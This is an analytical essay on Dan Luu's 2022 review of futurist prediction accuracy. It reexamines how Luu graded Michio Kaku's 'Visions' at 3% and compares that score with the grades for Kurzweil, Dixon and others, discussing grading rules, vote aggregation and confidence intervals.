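# Dan Luu's 2022 review of futurist accuracy and its grading of Michio Kaku

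## What did Dan Luu set out to test, and how did he grade predictions?

In September 2022, the programmer and essayist Dan Luu published "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy" on his website. He marked old predictions by well-known futurists true or false and tried to work out why most of them had failed. One of the futurists was Michio Kaku, a physics professor at the City University of New York. His publisher, Penguin Random House, also presents him as a cofounder of string field theory, a branch of theoretical physics. The American public knows him mainly through his popular science books, talk shows and national radio programme. Kaku's "accuracy", Luu's term for the share of graded predictions that came out correct, was 3%.

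Luu had been reading forecasts by people who want to know what problems humanity will face in 10 to 50 years so that they can choose useful work now. Very few of them have a track record at that range, so Luu proposed to judge their methods instead. He would take old forecasts whose dates had passed, see which methods had produced accurate ones, and then check whether current forecasters use the same methods. He left most of that last step to a later essay, so the 2022 piece is mostly about past forecasts.

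Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had addressed the same question in June 2022 in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He was replying partly to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future and warned against looking only at those famous for getting big things right. Luu judged futurists much more harshly than Karnofsky did. Linch (2022), who shared Luu's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum before reading all of it, reported that Luu also treated the futurists' poor record as evidence against the long-range forecasting of longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future when deciding what to work on now.

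### Whose predictions he graded

Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people to suit a conclusion. He excluded six of them. He could find no predictions by the artist Laurie Anderson beyond some song lyrics that supposedly foretold the September 11 attacks, and no set of predictions in English by Thorkil Kristensen. Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too far in the future to grade and read more like advice. John Zerzan seemed to Luu to be calling for social change rather than forecasting it. Luu considered Arthur Harkins and David Sears too obscure because Wikipedia had removed its article on Harkins and had never had one on Sears.

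Eight futurists remained, and only three made enough checkable predictions for Luu to score them as a percentage: Kaku, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Jacque Fresco and Gerard K. O'Neill wrote mostly about dates still to come, Luu found too few predictions by Buckminster Fuller, and John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler were too vague. All three scored futurists are famous, and a futurist may become famous for bold claims as easily as for true ones. Using an independent list protects against Luu's own preferences, but it doesn't make the eight a fair sample of everyone who forecasts.

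None of the eight futurists had a good record, so Luu had no successes to compare with the failures. He added some better predictors from memory, which he admitted could bias the comparison. They were the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan, who makes public bets, and Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s. As a precaution, he didn't read other people's evaluations of forecasting methods until he had written 98% of the essay. He then found that he mostly agreed with *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book on what good forecasters do. That agreement lends some support to his views on method, but it doesn't show whether he graded individual predictions correctly.

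Luu graded a single text or list for each of the three futurists to whom he gave a percentage. For Kurzweil, he used the bulleted predictions on Wikipedia, in the version that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited as proof of an 86% success rate. For Dixon, he used the introduction and one chapter of *Futurewise* (1998). For Kaku, he used *Visions: How Science Will Revolutionize the 21st Century* (1997), which he stopped reading somewhere in the middle.

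### The grading rules

Luu's main rule was to grade predictions as written, so he counted a prediction as true only if its full wording came true, including the date. He didn't list his rules, but they are evident from the comments he wrote beside his marks. For example, Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would use personal computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books". Computers the size of books existed, but Luu marked the prediction false because Kurzweil had joined the four sizes with "and". For the same reason, he marked false Kurzweil's forecast that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019.

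Reading predictions literally can also help a futurist. Dixon wrote that digital cameras would rival film by 2020. They did so long before then, so he had badly underestimated them, but Luu marked the prediction correct because it was literally true. Luu was also lenient about reasoning. Dixon predicted that software would always be full of bugs because programmers would constantly be rewriting it for new chips. Luu marked that prediction correct even though he thought the reason was plainly wrong.

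Luu graded most predictions as written, but some of his marks depended on his reading of what the futurist meant. For example, Kurzweil had said that by 2019 computers able to make their own art and music would emerge in all fields of the arts. Luu allowed that this was arguably true in a technical sense, but marked it false because reality was nowhere near the spirit of the claim.

Luu counts near misses as wrong. He made this explicit when he discussed a study by the consultancy Arb Research, which sorted predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein into right, wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky, who relied on the study, left out the whole middle group when he calculated accuracy. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases and count the near misses as wrong. If a writer had ten correct predictions, ten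 wrong ones and ten near misses, the writer's accuracy would be 50% (10 out of 20) by Karnofsky's method and 33% (10 out of 30) by Luu's.

Luu applied the same rule to predictions that came true late. Kurzweil expected that by the early 2000s blind people would be reading text and finding their way with machines that recognise their surroundings. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made some of this possible years later, and Luu marked the prediction false. One reader objected that forecasting an event fifty years ahead and being a year off is a very different error from forecasting one five years ahead that never happens. A plain hit rate counts both as misses. Luu accepted that scoring near misses has its uses, but called it a separate exercise whose results should not be compared with his. Yegge's nine predictions scored 4.5 points as written, and would have scored between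 7 and 8 if Luu had given credit for naming the right trend while missing on date, extent or detail.

Luu did not grade statements too vague for events to contradict, which excluded nearly everything in Naisbitt's *Megatrends*. He summarized one passage from the book as the claim that in the future people will think more about the future. He also excluded predictions that relied on a meaningless measure, such as Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, since whether it came true depends on what counts as a calculation.

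Luu also meant to exclude predictions about trends already under way. He did not grade Dixon's forecast that mainstream television would lose prime-time viewers, because the decline had begun years before Dixon wrote. But he applied the rule unevenly. He called Dixon's prediction that share trading would move to cheap online brokers "extremely boring" and noted that it was already happening when the book came out, yet counted it as correct. In this case, the inconsistency raised Dixon's score.

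Luu graded all the predictions himself. He printed them in an appendix with comments beside many of them, so readers can follow his reasoning, but nobody else graded the same texts to show how often another person would have disagreed. When he lacked the background to judge a prediction, he usually said so and moved on. He also skipped a few of Kurzweil's predictions about nanotechnology and flying vehicles that he didn't care to look up, saying the hit rate was so low that they made no difference. Skipping them is reasonable for a rough verdict but matters more for an exact percentage, because with fifty graded predictions one extra hit adds about two percentage points.

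### Predictions that something "may" happen

Luu's refusal to grade hedged statements affects Kaku more than his other exclusions do. Luu excluded them because a statement that something may happen holds whether or not it does. Arb Research had been more generous, giving an "unambiguously right" score to a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well" be used to the full. Luu would not have counted that as a prediction.

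One reader of the essay was at first annoyed that Luu faults futurists for being too certain, yet excludes the sentences in which they expressed doubt. The reader thought this gave careful authors no credit for their caution and limited the hit rate to their most confident statements.

The same reader then answered the objection, saying that faulting someone for overconfidence is mostly unrelated to building a track record. For a track record, "may" is worse than either a flat prediction or a stated probability, because it can't be tested as they can. A grader can mark flat predictions right or wrong and work out the share that came true. Stated probabilities allow a calibration curve, which compares the odds a forecaster gave with the results. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should have happened. None of the futurists gave probabilities.

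This answer seems right for "may" but is weaker for "likely", which Luu also treated as unfalsifiable in a few places in *Visions*. No single event can refute a claim that something is likely, but a batch of such claims can be tested. A writer who calls twenty things likely and sees three happen has judged badly. In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler told readers to put "probably" or "in my opinion" in front of every "will". If Luu's rule extended to a blanket disclaimer like that, any author could escape grading with one sentence in the preface.

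### The book he graded

*Visions* organizes its predictions around three scientific revolutions: the quantum revolution, which explained matter; the biomolecular revolution, which explained much of how life works; and the computer revolution. It also divides the future into three periods, which Norman Metzger listed in *Future Implausible*, his 1998 review for Issues in Science and Technology: up to 2020, from 2020 to 2050, and from 2050 to 2100 and beyond. Only the first period had ended when Luu wrote his review in 2022. For that period, Kaku predicted chips as cheap as scrap paper, "smart" homes and clothes, and treatments for many genetic diseases. He thought silicon would reach its physical limits after about 2020, and computing would have to move to optical, molecular or quantum machines.

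Kaku gave several reasons why readers should trust him more than earlier futurists. In the opening chapter, which the bookseller Biblio reproduces in part, he emphasized his interviews with more than 150 scientists over ten years. He wrote that the book reports an emerging consensus among the people doing the research, whereas the popular press prints the guesses of journalists, sociologists and novelists. He also cited the record of physicists, who helped develop television, radar, the transistor, the laser and the World Wide Web. He said his central reason was that scientists now know the basic laws behind quantum theory, computers and molecular biology, and can therefore tell in general where research will lead. He cautioned that surprises and "embarrassing gaps" were bound to turn up.

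Luu misread one line of this chapter. He wrote that Kaku singled out Kurzweil for "preposterous predictions about the decades ahead", such as holidays on Mars. In the chapter, those words describe science fiction writers, and the passage doesn't mention Kurzweil. The error doesn't affect any grade, but it makes Kaku look more scornful of a rival than he was.

Reviewers at the time doubted Kaku's reasons more than his near-term forecasts. Physics World's *Predicting the impact of science* (1998) called the book a serious attempt at a unified picture and praised the way Kaku linked the three revolutions. The reviewer didn't share his confidence in the interviews, because social and economic forces often shape the future more than science does. That objection also applies to Kaku's central reason, since the laws of physics may determine what engineers can build, but not what it will cost, who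 will buy it or in which year. The reviewer thought a commercial fusion plant by 2035 was an unsafe bet and found simple errors in the book, including the claim that a satellite discovered the radiation left over from the big bang in 1992. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had found it in 1965. Even so, the reviewer concluded that Kaku had presented a plausible vision of the century.

The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson (1998) was more critical in *Forecaster fails to detect any clouds*. He pointed out that forecasters had already pooled experts' views decades earlier, using the Delphi method, and that to his knowledge their results were no more reliable than anyone else's. He also found no materials scientists among the people Kaku had consulted, which was odd for a book about the uses of quantum physics. But he judged the forecasts for the first 20 years, which Luu would later grade, "pretty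 good". Kirkus Reviews was warmer about *Visions* and called Kaku a worthy successor to the astronomer Carl Sagan as a spokesman for science.

Luu's sample leaves out much of what these reviewers discussed. Kaku's book opens with an overview, followed by five chapters on computers, six on biology and medicine, and four on quantum physics and space, according to the contents list from Oxford University Press Canada. A reader who stops somewhere in the middle has read the overview, most or all of the computer chapters and perhaps some of the biology, but not the quantum chapters, which deal with Kaku's own field.

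The 3% comes entirely from the part of *Visions* that Luu read. He did not grade *Physics of the Future*, Kaku's 2011 book of forecasts reaching to 2100. Reviewing that book, Gershenfeld (2011) reported that Kaku had this time drawn on more than 300 interviews and had asked his experts to keep to technologies that existed at least as prototypes. Gershenfeld was unimpressed and called the result "a kind of future by committee".

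## How did Michio Kaku's predictions come out at 3%?

Luu gave one of Kaku's predictions half credit and marked the others he graded as false, for a score of 3%. He added that full credit for that one prediction would arguably make it 6%. Luu didn't state how many predictions he graded. One correct prediction rounds to 6% only if the total is 16, 17 or 18, and half credit out of any of those totals rounds to 3%. If he doubled the rounded 3% instead, the total could be anything from 15 to 20. Seventeen is a reasonable working figure inferred from these percentages.

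Luu's appendix has 27 entries for Kaku. Luu left eight ungraded, six because Kaku said only that something "may" happen or was likely, and two because Luu lacked the background in biology. He explained his mark for nine of the remaining 19, and all nine are misses. The half credit must have gone to one of the other ten, none of which can have earned a full point. Nineteen is slightly too many to fit the percentages exactly, so Luu may have counted a few closely related entries together.

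### Cheap chips and smart homes

Much of what Kaku expected for 2020 depended on very cheap computer chips. He predicted that a microprocessor would cost 10 cents in 2000, 1 cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020, making chips as cheap as scrap paper. He based this on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which he expected to hold without interruption until 2020. Luu marked the prediction false because the trend changed and microprocessors generally did not reach those prices.

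Kaku predicted that prices would fall more slowly than the trend behind his prediction implied, but his prediction still failed. A price that falls tenfold in a decade halves about every three years. In *Revolution Yet to Happen*, the computer engineers Bell and Gray (1997) estimated that processor speed and storage doubled every eighteen months, or grew a hundredfold per decade. One likely reason Kaku missed is that Moore's law is about transistors, not prices. A manufacturer who can fit twice as many transistors on a chip may sell a better chip for the same money instead of the same chip for half as much.

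In *Visions*, Kaku expected chips to cost a penny apiece by 2010. TechNewsWorld (2011) reported a talk in which he said they would reach that price in twenty years, or around 2031, which supports Luu's mark. In 1997, Bell and Gray also thought it likely that engineers would create thousands of kinds of specialized single-chip computers at almost no cost, although they were looking ahead to 2047.

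A more lenient grader would have the best case for giving Kaku credit on two misses about what cheap chips would lead to. Kaku wrote that they would give us "smart homes, cars, TVs, clothes, jewelry, and money". Luu marked this false because of the "and", and because Kaku implied that such things would be everywhere, but he called it a fairly good prediction of the direction of change. He said much the same about "We will speak to our appliances, and they will speak back". Many people could talk to a speaker or a television in 2020, but talking appliances were not universal. Both marks follow from Luu's rule of grading predictions as written.

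Enfascination's *The Future* (2021) called Kaku's picture of 2020 accurate and reproduced a scene from *Visions* about an ordinary working day. A car's computer warns the driver about a vehicle in the blind spot, and two colleagues meet by wall screen. Both had close equivalents by 2020. But the driver also pays bills by putting a smart card into a computer in the wall while a laser checks the iris, which never became a normal way to pay. The scene captures the general feel of 2020, but checking each detail turns up many errors.

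Luu found many other predictions that assumed chips would cost a tenth of a cent or less and ignored the cost of everything around the chip. He merged them into a single entry and marked it false, noting that this reduced the number of misses but shouldn't make much difference. He was right, since listing ten more of them separately would only have lowered Kaku's hit rate from about 3% to 2%.

Kaku also predicted that the internet would "wire up the entire planet" and grow into a membrane of millions of networks, creating an "intelligent planet". Luu marked this wrong because of the phrase "intelligent planet". That grade is doubtful, since nobody can test whether a planet is intelligent, and Luu left other equally vague statements ungraded. Removing the entry would barely change Kaku's score.

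### Commodity prices

Kaku expected commodity prices in 2020 to be 60% below their 1997 level. He thought raw material prices would continue their long decline because wealth would increasingly come from knowledge, trade would be global and electronic links would join the markets. Luu marked the prediction false because the CRB index, a widely used measure of commodity prices, was higher in 2020 than in 1997 and had risen further by 2022.

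On Luu's index, the prediction fails even if Kaku meant prices after inflation, which can fall while prices in dollars rise. An index that ended the period at or above its starting point in dollars could be down 60% in real terms only if general prices had reached at least two and a half times their starting level. US inflation between 1997 and 2020 was far lower than that.

### The end of silicon

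Kaku wrote that by 2020, as chip components shrank towards the size of molecules, "quantum effects will necessarily dominate and the fabled Age of Silicon will end". Luu graded two versions of this idea as false. One was that bottlenecks in silicon would stop advances in computer performance in or near 2020. Luu noted that progress had slowed long before then and did not stop at that point. The other was that computing and biology would then need optical, molecular, DNA and quantum computers to advance. Luu accepted that some of these machines might become critical later, but said they were not necessary around 2020.

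The later history of chips supports him. ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, a product page from the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, describes equipment for mass production in 2025–2026 that should let manufacturers keep shrinking chips into the next decade. ASML has an interest in that forecast, but the machines exist and print on silicon. Kaku himself no longer treated 2020 as the end. In *Michio Kaku*, a November 2021 interview with LSE Business Review, he said the golden age of silicon was "gradually coming to an end".

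Kaku had a reasonable point about the physics. Silicon did get harder to improve, but this happened earlier and more gradually than he expected, and engineers found ways to keep improving it.

### Printing chips with light

The same thing happened with lithography, the process of printing a circuit pattern onto silicon. Manufacturers print with light, and shorter wavelengths allow smaller features. Kaku predicted that they would have to switch from ultraviolet light to X-rays or electron beams to print features smaller than 0.1 micron (100 nanometres). Luu marked this false because modern "5nm" processes use extreme ultraviolet light.

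His reason is weaker than it looks. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history written for ASML, recounts that researchers originally called the technique "soft x-ray" lithography. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile of the technique's Japanese pioneer by the optics society SPIE, a research manager named Rick Freeman recommended renaming it extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography around 1993. One of his colleagues recalled that the name sounded like deep ultraviolet lithography, which was already in use, and that people immediately took to it. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, within the range that these researchers had called soft X-rays. Someone defending Kaku could therefore say that the industry did switch to X-rays under a different name.

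But the better reason Kaku's prediction fails is that ordinary ultraviolet light kept working far below 100 nanometres. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres can print features as small as 80 nanometres, and light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can print features as small as 38. This was possible partly because engineers placed purified water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, as Hofman (2023) describes in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*. By the end of 2004, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had announced working chips of the 90-nanometre generation made this way. Chipmakers later made features even smaller by printing a single layer in several overlapping exposures.

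The first commercial product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, did not appear until 2019. Deep ultraviolet machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Luu's grade holds regardless of what EUV is called.

Kaku's error was common among specialists. Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X‐Ray Lithography* (1991) reported that memory chips of 256 megabits or more would probably require soft X-rays. According to a paper on the website of Nokia, which owns Bell Labs, many people had predicted the end of optical lithography for years. None of the proposed replacements had succeeded when the paper appeared, largely because gradually improving the existing technology had always cost less than replacing it. Kaku seems to have reported working scientists' expectations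 fairly, and the scientists were wrong about the timing.

### The human genome and genetic disease

Kaku's strongest candidate for a correct prediction is that scientists would decode "the complete human genome" by 2005, giving us an "owner's manual" for a human being. Judging by Luu's arithmetic, it received at most half a point.

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, announced its result in 2003. yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* describes this as two years ahead of schedule, so Kaku had in effect repeated the project's official target. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US government's genome research institute, puts the 2003 sequence at over 90% of the genome and describes it as close to complete as the technology of the time allowed. In 2022, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium's *The complete sequence of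 a human genome* added the missing 8%, filling the gaps in every chromosome except Y.

Whether Kaku was right depends on what "complete" means. He was right, with two years to spare, if it means what most biologists and newspapers meant when they celebrated the project's completion in 2003. If it means every letter of the genome, he was wrong by at least 17 years. The 2003 meaning seems fairer, because Kaku was writing for the general public about a project whose goal was well known. Half credit would also be defensible under a strict rule.

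Luu declined to grade another of Kaku's biology predictions, that by 2020 "literally thousands of organisms will have their complete DNA code unraveled". He answered "Maybe?" because he wasn't sure whether the number was in the hundreds or the thousands. It was in the thousands well before the deadline. On 4 March 2013, the Genomes OnLine Database listed 2,427 genome projects as complete and published, according to *Reducing assembly complexity of microbial genomes with single-molecule sequencing*. Most of these organisms were probably microbes, since another database held 2,267 finished genomes of bacteria and archaea that January. Kaku hadn't restricted his prediction to plants and animals, so it came true as written.

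Kaku made this prediction somewhat less accurate by adding that progress in DNA sequencing would hit a bottleneck and stop in or near 2020. Luu listed that claim separately. It was wrong, at least judging by the number of genomes sequenced. *OrthoDB in 2020*, which describes a database that compares genes across species, notes that this number was still growing exponentially.

Kaku also predicted that doctors would eliminate many genetic diseases by injecting patients' cells with the correct gene. Luu graded this prediction without explaining why he gave it the mark he did. By 2020, doctors were using gene therapy for a few inherited conditions but had not eliminated many diseases with it, so the prediction was at best right about the direction of change. Luu said he wasn't qualified to judge Kaku's forecast that biologists would turn from sequencing DNA to working out what genes do.

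Two of Kaku's more striking medical statements, both hedged with "may", were not eligible for grading. He wrote that large classes of cancers "may be curable at last" without invasive surgery or chemotherapy, and that it "may be possible" for anyone on earth to have their DNA code stored on a CD.

### Virtual reality and the pace of science

Luu listed three related claims by Kaku about virtual reality: it would be "an integral part of the world", people would use full-body suits and electric-field sensors, and scientists would depend on exploring simulations inside it. Luu gave no reasons for his marks. The third claim is partly true, because simulation is now essential in many sciences, but researchers mostly run simulations on ordinary computers, without virtual reality.

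Three other entries are dated only to the 21st century. Kaku expected that researchers would find it difficult to work without some knowledge of quantum mechanics, computer science and biology, that "intense synergy" between these fields would speed up science, and that DNA research would let computing get past the limits of silicon by running on organic molecules. Luu took the wording to mean that these things would happen throughout the century, not just near its end. That reading is plausible, but only 22 years of the century had passed when he published his review, so a cautious grader might have waited to grade all three.

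Luu left out Kaku's statement that the future information highway would probably run on laser fibre optics, because much of it already did in 1997.

### The part of the book Luu graded

To avoid cherry-picking, Luu read *Visions* in order, but his list of predictions seems to stop well before the middle of the book. Rollins College's course page *Michio Kaku* reproduces the book's table of contents, which lists smart cars on page 38, virtual reality on page 40 and a section called "Doomed by the point one limit?" on page 41. Luu's list ends with the same subjects in the same order. The "point one limit" is almost certainly the 0.1-micron limit in lithography, the subject of the last specific prediction he graded.

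If so, the graded predictions come from the opening overview and the first of the five chapters on computers, which together make up roughly the first eighth of a book whose conclusion begins on page 355. The biology predictions would come from the overview, because the biology chapters start around page 140. Luu may have read further, but after lithography he recorded only "some more" hedged statements.

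The 3% therefore covers almost nothing about artificial intelligence or robots. Kaku's chapter "Machines that Think" begins on page 70, and his sections on intelligent agents and expert systems come shortly before it. Luu listed several statements about self-driving cars in 2010 and 2020 but didn't grade them because they were all "may" predictions. The graded forecast closest to AI was the one about talking appliances.

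Luu argued that even if the rest of the book were full of correct predictions, the overall rate would probably still be low. That doesn't follow, because so few predictions were graded. If the remaining chapters contained 17 more checkable predictions and all of them had come true, Kaku's hit rate would have been 51%. A stronger argument would have been that Kaku used the same methods throughout and so probably made the same kinds of mistakes.

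### How far the score could move

Most of the grades that Luu explained hold up. Kaku was wrong about the price of chips, commodity prices, the sudden end of silicon and the limits of ultraviolet light. Only a few predictions are open to disputes that could raise his score. The figures below assume that Luu graded 17 predictions, and each row adds to the one above it.

| Change to Luu's marks | Points | Predictions graded | Hit rate |
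|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 17 | 3% |
| Full credit for the half-credited prediction | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| "Thousands of organisms" graded as correct | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| Full credit for smart homes and talking appliances | 4 | 18 | 22% |

If the half credit was for something other than the human genome, giving the genome full credit would add another point and raise the last three rows to 12%, 17% and 28%. Dropping doubtful misses changes the score much less. Without the "intelligent planet" and the three predictions for the century as a whole, Kaku would have half a point out of 13, or 4%.

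The first three rows follow Luu's rule of grading predictions as written, but the last row does not, because smart jewelry and talking appliances were not everywhere in 2020. A grader who followed the rule but read "complete" generously and knew more biology could therefore have given Kaku between 11% and 17%.

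## How does Kaku's score compare with Kurzweil's and the others'?

Kaku's 3% is the lowest score that Luu calculated from a reasonable number of predictions. Four other futurists got nothing right, but each had very few predictions that could be checked. The table lists everyone Luu assessed.

| Predictor | What Luu used | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan | Caplan's own tally of his public bets | 23 of 23 | 100% (self-reported) |
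| Steve Yegge | One list of predictions from 2004 | 4.5 of 9 | 50% |
| Patrick Dixon | Introduction and one chapter of a book | 8 of 79 | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's bulleted list | 4 of 59 | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Opening part of a book | 0.5 of about 17 | 3% |
| Gerard K. O'Neill | Two books | None of a few | About 0% |
| Buckminster Fuller | One interview | None of a few | 0% |
| John Naisbitt | Part of a book | None of 1 | 0% |
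| Jacque Fresco | One book | None so far, but most not yet due | Unscored |
| Alvin Toffler | Part of a book | Mostly too vague | Unscored |
| Microsoft's leaders | Internal memos from the 1990s | No clear dates | Unscored |

The zero scores for Fuller, O'Neill and Naisbitt mean little. In his interview, Fuller predicted that people would travel by radio, reasoning that atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. O'Neill wrote mostly about 2081, and his forecasts for earlier dates, such as many space colonies by about 2010, all failed. Naisbitt made only one checkable prediction, about the price of a home computer in 2000, and a forecaster with almost any hit rate could miss once. Luu thought Naisbitt's general picture of the future was better than most of the others'.

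Caplan's perfect record isn't comparable either, because he mostly bets against claims he finds unrealistic. Luu quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who pointed out that Caplan was lucky with a couple of his bets. In 2008, Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by one month.

### Does the order of the futurists mean anything?

Only seven percentage points separate Kaku from Dixon, and one more hit would have added about six points to Kaku's score. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying hit rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which suits small samples, with Kaku's half-credited prediction counted as a full hit.

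| Futurist | Correct predictions | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaku | 1 of 17 | 6% | 1% to 27% |
| Kurzweil | 4 of 59 | 7% | 3% to 16% |
| Dixon | 8 of 79 | 10% | 5% to 19% |

All three could have the same underlying hit rate of 10%. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, but a direct comparison of Kaku and Dixon doesn't show one. Together they made 96 graded predictions, nine of them correct. If Kaku's 17 were drawn at random from the 96, he would get one hit or none about half the time.

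Kurzweil's place in the order depends on which predictions Luu counts. Luu noted that if he included some arguable predictions he had left out, Kurzweil would have 7 correct out of 62, or 11%, which would put him ahead of Dixon.

There is better evidence that Yegge outperformed the futurists by more than a slight margin. His interval, 23% to 77%, is entirely above Kurzweil's and Dixon's, though it overlaps slightly with Kaku's. But Luu chose Yegge because he remembered him as accurate, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead.

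The intervals also assume that each prediction succeeds or fails independently. Some predictions are related, so the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show. Several of Kaku's misses followed from his assumption about cheap chips. Kurzweil's list includes automated driving four times, under different dates and descriptions. Dixon expected speech recognition to take over telephone menus by 2002, force companies to redesign open offices by 2002 and make typing obsolete by 2008. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), an earlier grading by volunteers, gave the extreme example of someone making a thousand predictions about computer performance that would almost certainly succeed or fail together.

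Luu also tested the three futurists differently. Kaku's dated predictions were mostly for 2020, 23 years after his book came out, while many of Dixon's were for 2010 or earlier, at most 12 years after his book. For Kurzweil, Luu relied on a summary by Wikipedia's editors. The summary left out both his failed forecast of unbounded life expectancy by 2011 and his correct forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000.

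### Did Luu grade the three alike?

Luu didn't choose between a prediction's literal wording and its intended meaning in the same way for all three.

In the clearest example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would be able to give their computers spoken commands. Luu marked this correct because it was technically possible, even though it worked poorly and he thought the prediction failed in spirit. Kaku predicted talking appliances for 2020. These were also possible by then, but Luu marked the prediction false because they were not everywhere.

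This one decision is enough to change the ranking. If Luu had read Kaku as literally, Kaku would have scored 1.5 out of 17, or 9%, and finished ahead of Kurzweil. If he had instead judged Kurzweil's prediction by its spirit and failed it, Kurzweil would have dropped to 3 out of 59, or 5%. Luu may have treated the two differently partly because he read Kaku's predictions in a book, where the surrounding text suggested how far Kaku expected each change to go. He had much less context for Kurzweil's predictions, which he read as short bullets on Wikipedia.

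Luu wasn't consistent within each futurist's list either. Kurzweil predicted that people would use augmented-reality displays in eyeglasses by 2009, and Luu marked this wrong. Some people did use such displays, but Luu considered it absurd to count limited uses when pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. If he had read this prediction as literally as the one about spoken commands, he would have marked it correct.

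Luu was also inconsistent about Dixon's underestimates. He passed the one about digital cameras but failed Dixon's forecast that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from garages and bedrooms, because Dixon had drastically underestimated how many would. If "thousands" is read as a minimum, the prediction came true.

These inconsistencies make the differences between 3%, 7% and 10% even less meaningful. They don't all favour the same person, and even allowing for them, none of the three is a good forecaster.

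### How have other people graded Kurzweil?

Kurzweil has graded himself far more generously than Luu did. The journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, reports that in early 2010 Kurzweil said 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) were correct or "essentially correct". By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. His 86% comes from the 115 he marked entirely correct and another 12 he marked essentially correct, meaning that they would probably come true within a year or two. Armstrong later gave his volunteers a list that split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172. The total is a matter of judgement because it depends on how a grader splits up sentences.

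Some of the marks Kurzweil gave himself are hard to accept. He predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones in their pockets. One of his examples was a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. IEEE Spectrum also challenged his claim that three-dimensional chips were already common, citing a 2008 market survey's projection that they would have only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015. Rennie complained more broadly that Kurzweil accused critics of reading him too literally, then used the exact wording of his predictions to defend them.

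Luu based his 7% on a Wikipedia list that includes predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019, so the list only partly overlaps with the 147 predictions behind the 86%.

Armstrong's volunteers graded the 2009 predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that 42% of the ratings from his nine direct volunteers were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30% from a second group recruited through the website Youtopia. Luu considered the first group's data too sparse, because one person had rated every prediction, another had rated 68% of them, and the others had each rated less than half.

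Much of the gap between these figures and Luu's comes from partial credit. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten of the predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten gave Kurzweil 10–20%, mainly because the reader required every part of a prediction to be basically right. That rule is similar to Luu's and produced a score much closer to his.

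### How should graders add up the votes?

In 2020, Armstrong organized a similar assessment of 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made for 2019. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 rated every prediction. Kurzweil did much worse this time. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky reported that 52% of the predictions were flatly false and that false or weakly false ones outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky still placed Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine".

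Luu objected that these figures were shares of votes, so the fact that about 12% of votes were "true" doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions came true. The share would be the same if 12% of the volunteers had voted "true" on every prediction and the rest had voted "false", even though most volunteers would then have rejected every prediction. Luu also thought the totals were unreliable because some volunteers had skipped questions.

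Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, on a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"). Only three of the 105 averages rounded to 1, and only 32 predictions were clearly false, with averages of 4.5 or more. The other 70 were in between, and a strict grader would count them as misses.

A reader on the forum LessWrong recounted the votes after removing nine volunteers who had skipped many questions. The number of true predictions depended heavily on the rule:

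| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common rating is "true" | 14 | 13% |

The counts were the same with and without the nine volunteers, so the skipped questions made little practical difference. Luu's main objection still holds, because a share of votes is not a hit rate. But his preferred average can let a few dissenters outweigh a large majority. If eight people rate a prediction "true" and two rate it "false", the average is 1.8, so the prediction fails Luu's test.

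When the volunteers disagreed, it was often about wording. On Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants, "true" was the most common rating, but many people chose "false" or "weakly false", probably because they interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently. Luu counted his own version of that prediction as correct. Strict ways of counting the 2019 votes give Kurzweil a score between 3% and 13%, so Luu's 7% looks reasonable for someone who gives no partial credit.

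### Were some predictions late rather than wrong?

Some of the predictions Luu marked false came true later. Kurzweil predicted that "translating telephones" would let speakers of different languages talk to each other in the early 2000s. Luu marked this false, and in 2022 he still found the translations "comically bad", although they could help a tourist get around.

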